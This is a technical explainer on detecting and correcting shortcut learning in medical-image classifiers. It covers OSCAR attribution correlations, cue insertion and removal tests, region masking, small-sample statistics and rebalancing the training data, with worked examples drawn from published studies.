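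Hinns and Martens did not test the method on medical images. The method also depends on good outlines. It cannot score a cue that nobody has outlined, and scanner noise has no outline to draw. A single score is hard to interpret because its size depends on the heat-map method and the network, so the researchers recommend comparing it with the score of another segment or another model.

### Comparing three models

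OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations), which Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025, builds such comparisons into a statistical test. It asks whether a classifier relies on the same parts of the image as a network that predicts a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. The auditor needs three models:

- the tested model, which diagnoses the disease and may have learned a shortcut
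- a balanced model, trained on the same diagnosis with data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes
- an attribute model, trained on the balanced data to predict sex instead of disease

The auditor computes heat maps from all three models for the same held-out images and divides every image into the same regions. The regions can be square blocks, irregular patches that follow typical edges, or anatomical areas from an atlas. The auditor averages the heat in each region and ranks the regions within each image, with 1 as the most important. Ranking removes differences in scale between maps. For each model, the auditor then lists every region's median rank across all the images. If a region ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4 in five images, its median rank is 1.

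The tested model and the attribute model may have similar lists simply because both ignore the background. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced model's list can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts the tested model's ranks from the balanced model's, and keeps the errors, called residuals. It does the same for the attribute model. If tᵣ and aᵣ are the two residuals for region r, then

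partial correlation = Σ tᵣaᵣ / √(Σ tᵣ² × Σ aᵣ²)

A value near 1 means the tested model differs from the balanced model in the same regions, and in the same direction, as the attribute model does. A value near 0 means the two sets of differences are unrelated.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier detects pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the auditor suspects that it relies on the patient's sex. This invented example has five regions:

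| Region | Balanced rank | Tested rank | Sex rank | Tested residual | Sex residual | Region score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung bases | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| Upper lungs | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.02 |
| Heart | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Chest wall | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0.41 |
| Shoulders | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The fitted line for the tested model is 2.4 + 0.2 × balanced rank. It predicts a rank of 3.2 for the chest wall, but the actual rank is 1, so the residual is −2.2. Each region has one residual for its tested rank and one for its sex rank, and the products of these pairs add up to 7.2. The squared residuals add up to 9.6 for the tested ranks and 6.4 for the sex ranks, so the partial correlation is 7.2 / √(9.6 × 6.4) = 0.92. The ordinary correlation between the tested and sex ranks is only 0.60.

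The region score measures how much a region contributes to the correlation. It is the product of the region's residuals divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the regions' products. The heart has the highest score here, although both models rank it last, because both rank it lower than expected from the balanced model. A high score therefore does not always mark a region that the classifier relies on, so the auditor also has to check the signs of the residuals. Negative residuals, like those for the chest wall, mean that both models give the region extra importance.

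A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a correlation this strong. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the regions and recalculates the partial correlation. With five regions, the sex ranks have 120 possible orders, and 14 of them give a partial correlation at least as far from zero as 0.92. The p-value is therefore about 0.12, which is weak evidence despite the high correlation. Achara and colleagues used many more regions and 10,000 shuffles. They also recalculated the correlation on 10,000 random resamples of the test images to see how much it depended on which patients were in the test set.

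The permutation test treats regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring regions usually have similar heatmap values. Most of the experiments used Grad-CAM, which produces a 7-by-7 grid of only 49 values for a standard network. Enlarging this grid to the image's size and dividing it into 196 blocks adds no information, so the p-values may overstate the evidence.

### Results on faces, X-rays and brain scans

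Achara and colleagues deliberately trained biased models. For the chest X-rays, they used 10,000 CheXpert images in which nearly all the women had pleural effusion and nearly all the men did not. The exceptions were 25 women without effusion and 25 men with it. The balanced training set had 2,500 images for each combination of sex and effusion. They did the same with hair colour and sex in photographs of faces, and with Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans.

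With ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, the partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 on the X-rays, depending on how the images were divided. It was 0.96 to 0.97 on the faces and 0.89 on the brain scans. InceptionV3, another convolutional network, had lower values, 0.76 to 0.80 on the X-rays and 0.85 to 0.86 on the faces.

The correlation fell as the researchers added discordant images, up to 2,000 in each of the two rare groups. It dropped towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the faces. Worst-group accuracy rose over the same range, so the correlation tracked the shortcut. The plain correlation between the tested and attribute models changed much less. Results were stable when the researchers retrained the models with different seeds, although the best heat-map method varied between networks.

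The researchers suggest that a correlation that turns negative points to a localised cue, and one that fades to zero points to a diffuse cue. They acknowledge that this is uncertain. Effusion also appears in different places in different patients, which could blur the lists even if there is no diffuse cue.

The median can also hide a shortcut that the classifier uses on a minority of images. If a tag is the most important region in 20% of images and unimportant in the rest, its median rank will hardly change. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) extends OSCAR by computing contribution maps for each image and grouping those with similar patterns, much as SpRAy groups heat maps.

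### Encoding an attribute and using it

A linear probe tests whether an attribute can be predicted from a classifier's internal representation of an image. This is simpler than running OSCAR, but a high AUC does not show that the classifier uses the attribute for its diagnosis. Achara and colleagues trained a probe to predict sex from the last layer of their effusion classifiers. For ResNet50, the probe's AUC was 0.924 on the biased model and 0.909 on the balanced one. The balanced model had almost as much information about sex, but its worst-group accuracy was much higher. The AUCs differed more for InceptionV3 (0.877 on the biased model and 0.758 on the balanced one), so a probe can sometimes detect a difference between the models.

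Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether an effusion classifier used the patient's age as a shortcut. They added a second output that predicted age and adjusted the training so that the network kept more or less information about age. They trained 125 models on each version of the data, balanced and biased, and measured how much the error rates varied with age. Among models that contained similar amounts of age information, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

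Performance can also vary with an attribute for reasons other than a shortcut. Brown and colleagues studied a skin classifier that contained a lot of information about age and missed acne more often in older patients. Changing the amount of age information did not consistently change this gap, so an age shortcut was probably not the cause.

However, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compared models with different training settings and found that the more accurately a probe could predict an attribute from a model, the less equally that model tended to treat groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that recognised X-rays with no abnormality, and 0.59 for sex in pneumothorax models. Brown and colleagues also found such a link among models trained on the biased data, but not among those trained on the balanced data. A probe may therefore help an auditor compare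 several models trained on the same biased data, but its score for a single model cannot show whether that model has a shortcut. The same applies to most of the embedding tests that Cajas and colleagues collected.

### Correcting the model at test time

Achara and colleagues also used the region scores to correct a biased model without retraining it. They calculated a second set of scores measuring what the tested model shares with the balanced model after accounting for the attribute model, and subtracted it from the first. In the resulting map, positive values mark regions linked to the shortcut and negative values mark regions linked to the task.

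A convolutional network usually averages its last feature maps over the whole image before it makes a diagnosis. The correction replaces this with a weighted average. If m is the combined map's value at a location, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, then

weight = 1 − αm where m is negative, and 1 − βm elsewhere

The positive numbers α and β control how strongly the correction boosts task regions and suppresses shortcut regions. A large β can make a weight negative, which reverses that region's contribution. As a control, the researchers moved the map's values to the wrong places. The worst-group accuracies were:

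| Images and network | Uncorrected | Corrected | Misplaced map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The correction worked well for one network on faces, where hair and facial features have fairly fixed positions. On the X-rays, it helped ResNet50 slightly and made InceptionV3 slightly worse. Even the corrected X-ray models misclassified about two thirds of the patients in the worst group, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers suggest that a fixed map suits effusion poorly because the fluid's location varies. They did not try the correction on brain scans.

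Achara and colleagues chose α and β using three quarters of the balanced test set and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, repeating this until each quarter had been used once for evaluation. A developer would therefore need extra labelled images in which disease and sex are not linked. The method also requires a balanced model, and they reported that their balanced models had much better worst-group accuracy than the biased ones. Using the balanced model for diagnosis would often make more sense than correcting the biased one.

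### What a small project needs

OSCAR needs images that line up, so that a region shows roughly the same anatomy in every patient. Frontal chest X-rays roughly line up, and software can align brain scans to an atlas. Skin photographs usually don't line up, because the lesion and the ruler can be anywhere in the image. For these, pooling by named segment is better, and drawing the outlines by hand is feasible for a few hundred images.

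The auditor also needs each training image labeled for the suspected attribute, but does not have to know where the cue is or what it looks like.

A balanced training set is the hardest requirement for a small project to meet. The biased brain-scan data included only four healthy men and two women with Alzheimer's disease, so a training set with groups of equal size could use just eight of the 320 people, two from each group. Achara and colleagues could train a balanced model because the full collection had more people from these two groups, whom they had left out of the biased set. Their balanced set had 57 to 88 people in each group.

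With fewer people, the balanced model may learn little about the disease, and its heat maps may be mostly noise. Controlling for noisy maps removes almost nothing, so the partial correlation ends up close to the plain correlation, which was much less sensitive to the shortcut in these experiments. An auditor should check that the balanced model can diagnose the disease in held-out patients before using it as a reference.

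## Confirming a suspected cue and measuring its cost

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on a cue by adding the cue to images that lack it, or removing it from images that have it, and checking whether the prediction changes. The rest of the image should stay the same. In a related test, the auditor hides the part of the image that shows the disease and checks whether the classifier still gets the diagnosis right. Each test needs a control because these edits produce images unlike those in the training data, which can change a prediction even if the classifier doesn't rely on the cue.

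### Inserting the cue

Suppose a skin classifier correctly labels 100 moles as benign, and none of the images contains a ruler. An auditor cuts rulers out of other images and pastes one beside each mole, and 37 predictions change to malignant. When the auditor instead pastes a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place on each original image, five predictions change. The patch covers the same skin and also has sharp edges, so pasting alone might explain about five of the 37 changes. The ruler's appearance probably explains the other 32 or so.

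Because both tests use the same moles, the auditor can compare the results mole by mole. If three moles changed class in both tests, then 34 changed only with the ruler and two only with the patch. If the ruler and the patch had the same effect, each of the 36 moles that changed in only one test would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in 100 million tries.

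Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, ran a similar test on a skin classifier with an AUC of 0.869. They had identified black frames and rulers as possible cues by clustering the classifier's heat maps together with the images. They added each of these to 884 images. For comparison, they also added red circles, which do not occur naturally in the skin collections they considered. The table shows how much the classifier's score changed, in percentage points.

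| Added feature | Average, malignant lesions | Average, benign lesions | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.8 | 32.0 | 63.7 |
| Ruler | 2.2 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 2.3 | 1.5 | 15.5 |

Adding a black frame raised the number of benign lesions classified as malignant from 31 to 228. The ruler had no more effect on average than the circle, so the test supported only the suspicion about the frame. But the circle is a poor control for the frame, because a frame alters much more of the image. A grey or white frame would have shown whether the classifier responded to darkness or to any border.

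The auditor should also test whether adding a cue linked to health to images of disease makes the classifier miss the disease. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment on a classifier whose training data had coloured patches only in benign images. Adding patches to malignant images significantly increased misdiagnosis. A test on benign moles alone would not reveal these missed cancers.

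For a diffuse cue such as scanner noise, the auditor adds the noise to the whole image. A suitable control is noise of the same strength with a different texture.

### Removing the cue

Removing a text tag from a black background is easy, but a chest drain crosses the lung, so the edit has to fill in the tissue behind it. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, warn that comparing the classifier's accuracy on patients with and without drains, without editing the images, cannot confirm a shortcut, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

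One image generator can add or remove pacemakers, drains and rulers while changing only a small area of the image. A proposed test of whether these edits measure reliance on a cue is to train classifiers on data in which 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive images contain it. If the edits work, they should change the scores most for the classifier with the most biased training data.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a cue that affects the whole image, the X-ray view (front-to-back or back-to-front). They trained ten classifiers for pleural effusion on data with increasingly strong links between effusion and view, then used a generator to change the view in the test images. This changed 11% of the predictions when the training data had no link and 47% when the link was strongest. The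 AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary testing gave little sign of this reliance on the view.

The 11% is the control. An auditor with only one classifier would not know this figure and could mistake it for evidence of a shortcut. Edits can also alter the disease or fail to remove the cue. After the view changed, a separate classifier's effusion prediction matched the original label in only 73% of images, although some mismatches may be that classifier's own errors. When Xing and colleagues edited medical devices in another X-ray collection, a separate classifier detected the intended result 73% of the time.

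An auditor can therefore use the same tool to replace an equally large area of ordinary tissue, and check by eye that the cue is gone. With only a few hundred images, retouching them by hand may be more practical than training a generator. Xing and colleagues' generator changed the view successfully in 99% of cases after adapting to 5% of a large X-ray collection, but that 5% was still thousands of images.

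### Hiding the diagnostic region

If a classifier can still recognise melanoma when the lesion is covered, it must be getting information from elsewhere. Testing the existing classifier on covered images shows whether it can use the surroundings. Training a new classifier on covered images shows whether the dataset contains a usable cue, but the original classifier may not rely on that cue.

Covering part of an image can itself disrupt a convolutional network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in everyday photographs. The network increasingly classified the photographs as crossword puzzles, mazes or cartons, apparently in response to the pattern of squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its predictions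 were largely unrelated to the subject.

A fall in accuracy after covering the lesion therefore does not prove that the classifier used the lesion. The auditor should also cover an equally large area elsewhere and compare the two results. Jain and colleagues found that covering part of an image distorted predictions much less when they retrained the network on images with half the squares randomly covered. With a vision transformer, they could leave out the covered patches, and the model mostly kept its original predictions.

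The colour and shape of the mask also matter. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that grey masks work better than black ones, and examined how a mask's shape can reveal the object it hides. A black mask cut to the outline of a melanoma still shows its irregular border. Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, who trained and tested a network on skin images with the lesions blacked out. The AUC was above 0.73, only about ten points lower than with the lesions visible, and it hardly changed when they replaced the outlines with rectangles. A rectangle fitted to each lesion still reveals its size, so using the same size of box in every image is safer.

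### Chest X-rays without lungs

*Mask of Truth* applied region hiding to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and 1,345 retinal photographs from Chákṣu, an Indian collection taken with three cameras. The researchers trained convolutional networks on each of five versions of each dataset, using five-fold cross-validation. One version kept the full images, two hid the lungs or the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and two kept only those regions. In each pair, one version followed the region's precise outline and the other used a rectangular box.

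The preprint of *Mask of Truth* gives these results for a network trained on full X-rays to detect effusion:

| Visible part of the test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| Only the lungs, along their outline | 0.47 |
| Only a box around the lungs | 0.91 |

The network detected effusion well with the lungs removed from the images, but did no better than chance when shown only the lungs. This isn't clear evidence of a shortcut, because effusion is fluid around the lungs and a precise lung outline may exclude it. The box around the lungs restores the area between and beside them, which includes much of the relevant anatomy.

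Networks trained and tested with the whole box hidden provide stronger evidence, with AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A baseline using only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60. The image borders therefore contained information beyond these three facts, although the networks could have been detecting other signs that a patient was very ill.

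A radiology resident with five years of experience also examined 75 of the test images, 15 from each version. In the images with hidden lungs, the resident found two of the 35 cases of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This suggests that the networks used information doctors do not normally use. But the resident had not trained on thousands of masked images, as the networks had, and did not know the X-ray view. The diagnoses were difficult even on the full images.

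The eye results looked more reassuring. For glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, the AUC was 0.68 on full images, 0.78 with only the disc visible, 0.58 with the disc hidden, and 0.44 when a box covered it. But when the researchers enlarged the disc outlines in only one class, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0 for the network trained on discs alone. Disc size does not by itself indicate glaucoma, so the network may have been using the wrong feature within the right region, a kind of shortcut that hiding the region cannot detect.

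The researchers also tested the networks on full images from other collections. Networks trained on full images had AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72 for the five chest diseases, while those trained with a box over the lungs had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58. The second group's training data included no uncovered X-rays, which may explain part of its poor performance.

### Cancer images cut to 20 pixels

Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis*, used 13 public cancer datasets, including skin images, stained tissue, breast ultrasound and lung scans. They kept only five squares of 20 by 20 pixels from each image, one from each corner and one from the centre. They trained four common convolutional networks on each set of squares, expecting an accuracy of about 50%. On the corners of one skin dataset, the accuracy was 93%, close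 to the 94% to 95% for whole images.

However, 50% is the wrong baseline if one class is larger than the other. All four networks had the same accuracy, 93.42%, on all four corners of this dataset. They would get this result if they assigned every image to the same class and that class made up 93.42% of the test images.

The results for a dataset of bowel tissue show that this happened in at least some cases. One network had an accuracy of 81.36% on three sets of corner squares. Its precision (the share of its positive answers that were correct) was also 81.36%, and its recall (the share of positive images it found) was 100%. This combination is possible only if the network labelled every image positive. (The column headings in the paper's table are in the wrong order, but this reading of the figures fits the formula for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.) The researchers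 had balanced the classes for this experiment, but evidently not in the test set. None of the four networks scored more than about 1.5 points above 81.36% on any set of squares.

In another run on the bowel images, accuracy reached 90% for squares from the centre. But these images show tissue from edge to edge, so the colour or texture of a small square may be a legitimate sign of disease. On ISIC 2019, accuracy with balanced classes was mostly close to chance. The study is therefore weaker evidence of shortcuts than it would seem from its highest accuracies.

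The test is still easy to repeat on a small dataset. The auditor should choose squares that contain no relevant tissue and report the AUC or the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class). With two classes, a network that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both.

### Chest drains and the size of the training set

An auditor who has real images with and without a cue can also compare results on them directly, with the caveat that Weng and colleagues raise. In the pneumothorax study described earlier, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues built three test sets from each of two hospital collections. Each set had 300 X-rays showing a collapsed lung and 300 showing neither a collapsed lung nor a drain. The three sets differed in whether all, half or none of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. Two data science students with no experience in medical imaging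 labelled the drains in the CheXpert images and discarded images on which they could not agree.

The researchers trained on 4,000 to 24,000 CheXpert images, drawing each training set three times. The mean AUCs were:

| Training images | CheXpert, drains | CheXpert, no drains | NIH-CXR14, drains | NIH-CXR14, no drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 8,000 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
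| 16,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 24,000 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

With six times as many images, the gap on CheXpert narrowed only from 0.10 to 0.08. On the external images, it stayed between 0.12 and 0.17. The classifier did worst on the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Patients with drains may also have had larger and more visible collapses, so the study does not prove that the drain caused the gap. Erasing the drains and measuring the scores again would help separate the two explanations. The test sets also contain no X-rays showing a drain without a collapsed lung, so they cannot show how often a drain causes a false alarm.

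### From reliance to cost

A change in 37% of predictions does not mean that accuracy will fall by 37 points in practice. The cost depends on how often patients at the new clinic have the cue and the disease in each combination:

expected accuracy = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group × accuracy in the group)

Suppose an audit of the earlier ruler collection produces these accuracies:

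| Group | Accuracy | Share in the collection | Share at a new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, ruler | 95% | 45% | 25% |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| Mole, ruler | 55% | 5% | 25% |
| Mole, no ruler | 97% | 45% | 25% |

The expected accuracy is 92% in the collection and 77% at the new clinic, so the change in the use of rulers lowers accuracy by about 15 points. The worst-group accuracy, 55%, does not depend on the share of images in each group, so it is useful when the developer does not know where the classifier will be used. The 77% estimate assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same at the new clinic. Developers can check this on an external test set if someone records the cue in it.

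Researchers can measure a cue's contribution more directly when they add the cue themselves. *ICON decomposition* (2026) added a picture of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, trained ten models, and calculated how much of each model's balanced accuracy came from relying on the lens.

### What 20 images can show

In a small dataset, the worst group may have only 20 test images. If the classifier gets 14 of them right, its accuracy is 70%, but another 20 patients could easily give a different result. The Wilson interval, which works better for small groups than the usual "plus or minus" formula, estimates the range of plausible accuracies. If p is the observed accuracy, n the number of images and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, then

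interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 out of 20, this gives 48% to 85%. The classifier could be close to guessing on this group or quite good. The interval narrows slowly as the group grows:

| Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |

Worst-group accuracy also tends to be underestimated in small samples, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is often low partly by chance. Suppose the true accuracy is 80% in all four groups, with 20 test images in each. The chance that at least one group scores 70% or less is about 58%. Reporting all four accuracies with their confidence intervals helps readers judge whether the lowest score could be due to chance.

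Cross-validation can make better use of rare images. In the ruler collection, it lets the auditor test on all ten melanomas without a ruler, instead of the two or so in a random test set. With five folds, however, the predictions come from five different networks, so they are better evidence about the training method than about any single classifier.

### Patients and seeds

The formula assumes that the images are independent, but images of the same patient usually aren't. If each patient contributes m images and the results for two images of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of images is

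effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 20 images of five patients and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 20 / 2.5 = 8, so the interval should be much wider than the table suggests. Alternatively, one can repeatedly draw patients at random with replacement, keeping each patient's images together, and measure how much the accuracy varies, but this is also unreliable with only five patients.

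All of a patient's images must also be on the same side of the split. BreakHis, one of the tissue datasets that Okonoda and colleagues used, has 7,909 images from only 82 patients. If a developer divides these images at random, nearly every patient will appear in both the training and test sets. A network can then score well by recognising a patient's tissue or the stain on the slide.

Training with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. Resampling the training images, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did, also shows how much it depends on which images were available. Across their three runs, the standard deviation of the AUC was at most 0.018 on CheXpert but up to 0.042 on the external images, so classifiers that seem equally good at the original hospital can differ more elsewhere. An auditor who tests five seeds on the same 20 images still has a sample of only 20 images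 and should not count the results as 100 independent ones.

### Testing a correction

Suppose a correction raises the number of correct answers in the worst group from 10 of 20 to 14 of 20. To judge whether this could be chance, the auditor needs to know how many images the correction fixed and how many it broke. If it fixed six and broke two, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time. If it fixed four and broke none, the probability would be 12.5%. If it fixed six and broke none, raising the score to 16 of 20, the probability would be about 3%. With a group of 20, the auditor can therefore detect a dramatic improvement but cannot reliably distinguish a modest one from none.

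Insertion tests can provide more evidence from the same collection, because they can use any held-out image without the cue. Palepu and Beam made two versions of each test set by stamping a symbol on all the positive X-rays in one and on all the negative X-rays in the other. A classifier that relies on the symbol should do very well on the first version and very badly on the second. After a successful correction, both scores should be close to the score on unmarked images. The auditor has to check all three scores, because a classifier that has learned nothing would also score about the same on both versions. The inserted rulers should also differ from any the developer used to make the correction, because the correction might work only for those.

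These tests measure reliance on one cue. A corrected classifier may stop using rulers and start using dark corners, so the other cues on the list need retesting. Measuring performance at another hospital requires images from that hospital.

A test set also loses its value if the developer uses it to tune the correction. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that have no effect, so the true accuracy on the worst group stays at 60%. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one setting would score 80% or more on 20 images would be about 65%. Results on the same images are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but the best score is still likely to be too high.

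The developer should therefore choose the settings on separate validation patients and use the test set once, at the end. If there are too few patients for this, the developer can use nested cross-validation, holding out each group of patients in turn and choosing the settings by cross-validation within the rest. If the developer changes the correction after seeing the final result, the test patients have become validation data, and a fair test requires new ones.

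## Changing the images and the balance of the training data

Once tests confirm that a classifier relies on a cue, a developer can break the link between the cue and the label in the training data and retrain the classifier. One way is to edit the images by cropping out the cue, painting over it, or adding it to images of both classes. Another is to leave the images unchanged and adjust how much each group of images counts in training. This second method requires only a record of which images contain the cue, but it works only if the dataset has enough images that don't follow the usual pairing of cue and label.

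### Cropping to the organ

Cropping a chest X-ray to a box around the lungs removes letters, arrows and image borders, including any the developer has not noticed. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) tested whether cropping helps. They trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 UK hospitals, then retrained the best three on cropped images. A separate network, trained on another collection, located the lungs.

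Cropping made the results slightly worse on 11,204 X-rays from Leeds, which supplied no training images. The best classifier's AUC was 0.78 with full X-rays and 0.77 with cropped ones. On 852 X-rays from a Spanish hospital, two of the three classifiers did slightly better with cropping. But the creators of the Spanish collection had already cropped its images, which may have helped the classifiers trained on crops.

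Harkness and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did worse in Leeds because cropping had removed shortcuts outside the chest, such as letters. If so, a small drop could be a good sign, since other UK hospitals may mark their X-rays in similar ways. However, the researchers did not erase the letters alone, so the loss of useful anatomy could also explain the drop. The evidence is mixed on whether cropping helps to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia. On patients with other kinds of pneumonia, the best classifier's error rate was 0.40 with full images and 0.51 with cropped ones, but another test suggested that cropping might help.

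Cropping cannot remove a cue that lies inside the organ. Heat maps still highlighted tubes and wires crossing the lungs after cropping. Cropping also fails with cues spread across the image, such as the view from which the X-ray was taken. In the UK training data, 83% of the COVID-19 X-rays were front-to-back views, compared with 65% of the others. The cropped version of the best classifier raised more false alarms on front-to-back X-rays than the full version did. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020) found that a network could identify the view perfectly (AUC 1.0) and that its heat maps highlighted pixels throughout the image, including in the lungs.

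### Painting over the cue

Inpainting replaces only the cue, using a network that fills a masked area with plausible pixels. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used it in the coloured-patch experiment mentioned earlier. Their dataset had 19,298 benign skin images, 46% with a coloured calibration patch, and 2,506 malignant ones, none with a patch. They trained one classifier on the original training set and another on a copy with skin painted over every patch.

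The researchers enlarged the masks to cover each patch completely before filling them, because the inpainting network could use any leftover colour to rebuild the patch. They also trained the network only on images without patches.

The table shows the share of test images that each classifier got right.

| Test images | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
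| Benign, patch painted over | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Malignant, unedited | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |

The retrained classifier no longer needed the patch to recognise benign lesions, but it still missed almost half of the cancers when a patch appeared beside them. Painting skin over the same area did not have this effect, so the patch was responsible, not the loss of the tissue it covered. One likely reason is that the classifier's training data contained no patches. Removing a cue from the training data prevents the classifier from linking it to a diagnosis, but does not teach it to ignore the cue.

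Inpainting can also create a new shortcut, because only benign images had patches and so only benign images contained painted skin. Nauta and colleagues saw little sign that the retrained classifier had learned to associate painted skin with benign lesions, but one check leaves some doubt. When they painted over random areas of images without patches, the original classifier's sensitivity (the share of cancers it caught) fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, while the retrained classifier's fell further, from 86.8% to 79.3%. Some of the painted areas covered part of the lesion, but that was true for both classifiers. Painting over random areas in images of both classes during training would weaken any such association.

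### Adding the cue to both classes at random

If a cue is equally common in both classes, following it no longer lowers the training loss. Adding cues without removing the existing ones achieves this only partly. In the ruler collection, 90% of melanomas and 10% of moles have a ruler. Suppose the developer pastes a ruler into a random share q of the images that lack one. The proportions become

melanomas with a ruler = 0.9 + 0.1q

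moles with a ruler = 0.1 + 0.9q

Suppose 90% of melanoma images and 10% of mole images contain a ruler. Pasting a ruler into a random fraction q of the images without one reduces the gap between the classes to 0.8(1 − q). When q is one half, 95% of melanomas and 55% of moles have a ruler, a gap of 40 points. The gap closes only when every image has a ruler, which leaves the classifier no examples of skin without one. Painting over all the existing rulers and then pasting one into a random half of each class is better. Choosing a new half for each pass through the data makes it harder for the network to memorise which images have a ruler.

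*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) tested random pasting on images from gallbladder operations. The network, trained on 1,843 images from 201 videos, marks where it is safe or dangerous to cut. Surgeons usually hold their instruments in the safe zone, so the network can learn to use the instruments' position as a shortcut.

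The researchers cut 215 instruments out of frames from the training videos and pasted them at random positions and angles. To test the result, they chose pairs of video frames in which the instruments had moved but the background had hardly changed. A network that ignores the instruments should mark the same zones in both frames. The researchers measured how much the two sets of zones overlapped in 23 short videos, on a scale where 1 means identical.

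| Added to each training image | Mean overlap | Lowest overlap in any video |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| One black shape | 0.876 | 0.674 |
| Two black shapes | 0.879 | 0.652 |
| One instrument | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two instruments | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three instruments | 0.897 | 0.780 |

The black shapes with the outlines of instruments barely helped, so the improvement came from the instruments' realistic appearance and not just from covering parts of the image. With two instruments, the overlap rose in 19 of the 23 videos. Retraining only the network's last layer did not help (0.872).

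This approach also works for cues that have no outline. Surgeons point the light at the area where they are working, so brightness was another possible shortcut. When Protserov and colleagues simulated extra light in the predicted safe zone, 5% of the pixels that the network had marked as dangerous changed to safe. After they trained the network on images with bright spots at random positions, 1.5% changed.

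These tests measure consistency, so a network that is consistently wrong can still do well on them. Accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed about the same, but those images contained the same link between equipment and safe zones. The researchers had no images from less experienced surgeons, whose instruments may be in the wrong place. The study therefore shows that the network relied less on the equipment, but not that it would be more accurate when less experienced surgeons operate.

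### Discarding, oversampling and reweighting

Developers can also balance the data without editing any images. The simplest method is to discard images until the groups for all four combinations of label and cue are the same size. In the ruler collection, the smaller groups have ten images each, so this leaves 40 of the 200 images.

Reweighting keeps every image but makes the rare ones count more in the average loss. A common formula is

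weight = share of the image's class in the whole dataset / share of its class among images with the same cue value

Half of the images in the collection show melanoma, but the share is 10% among images without a ruler and 90% among images with one. Each melanoma image without a ruler therefore gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each one with a ruler gets 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. The ten melanoma images without rulers then count as much in total as the 90 with rulers, and the ten mole images with rulers count as much as the 90 without. Oversampling has much the same effect, because it shows the network the rare images more often.

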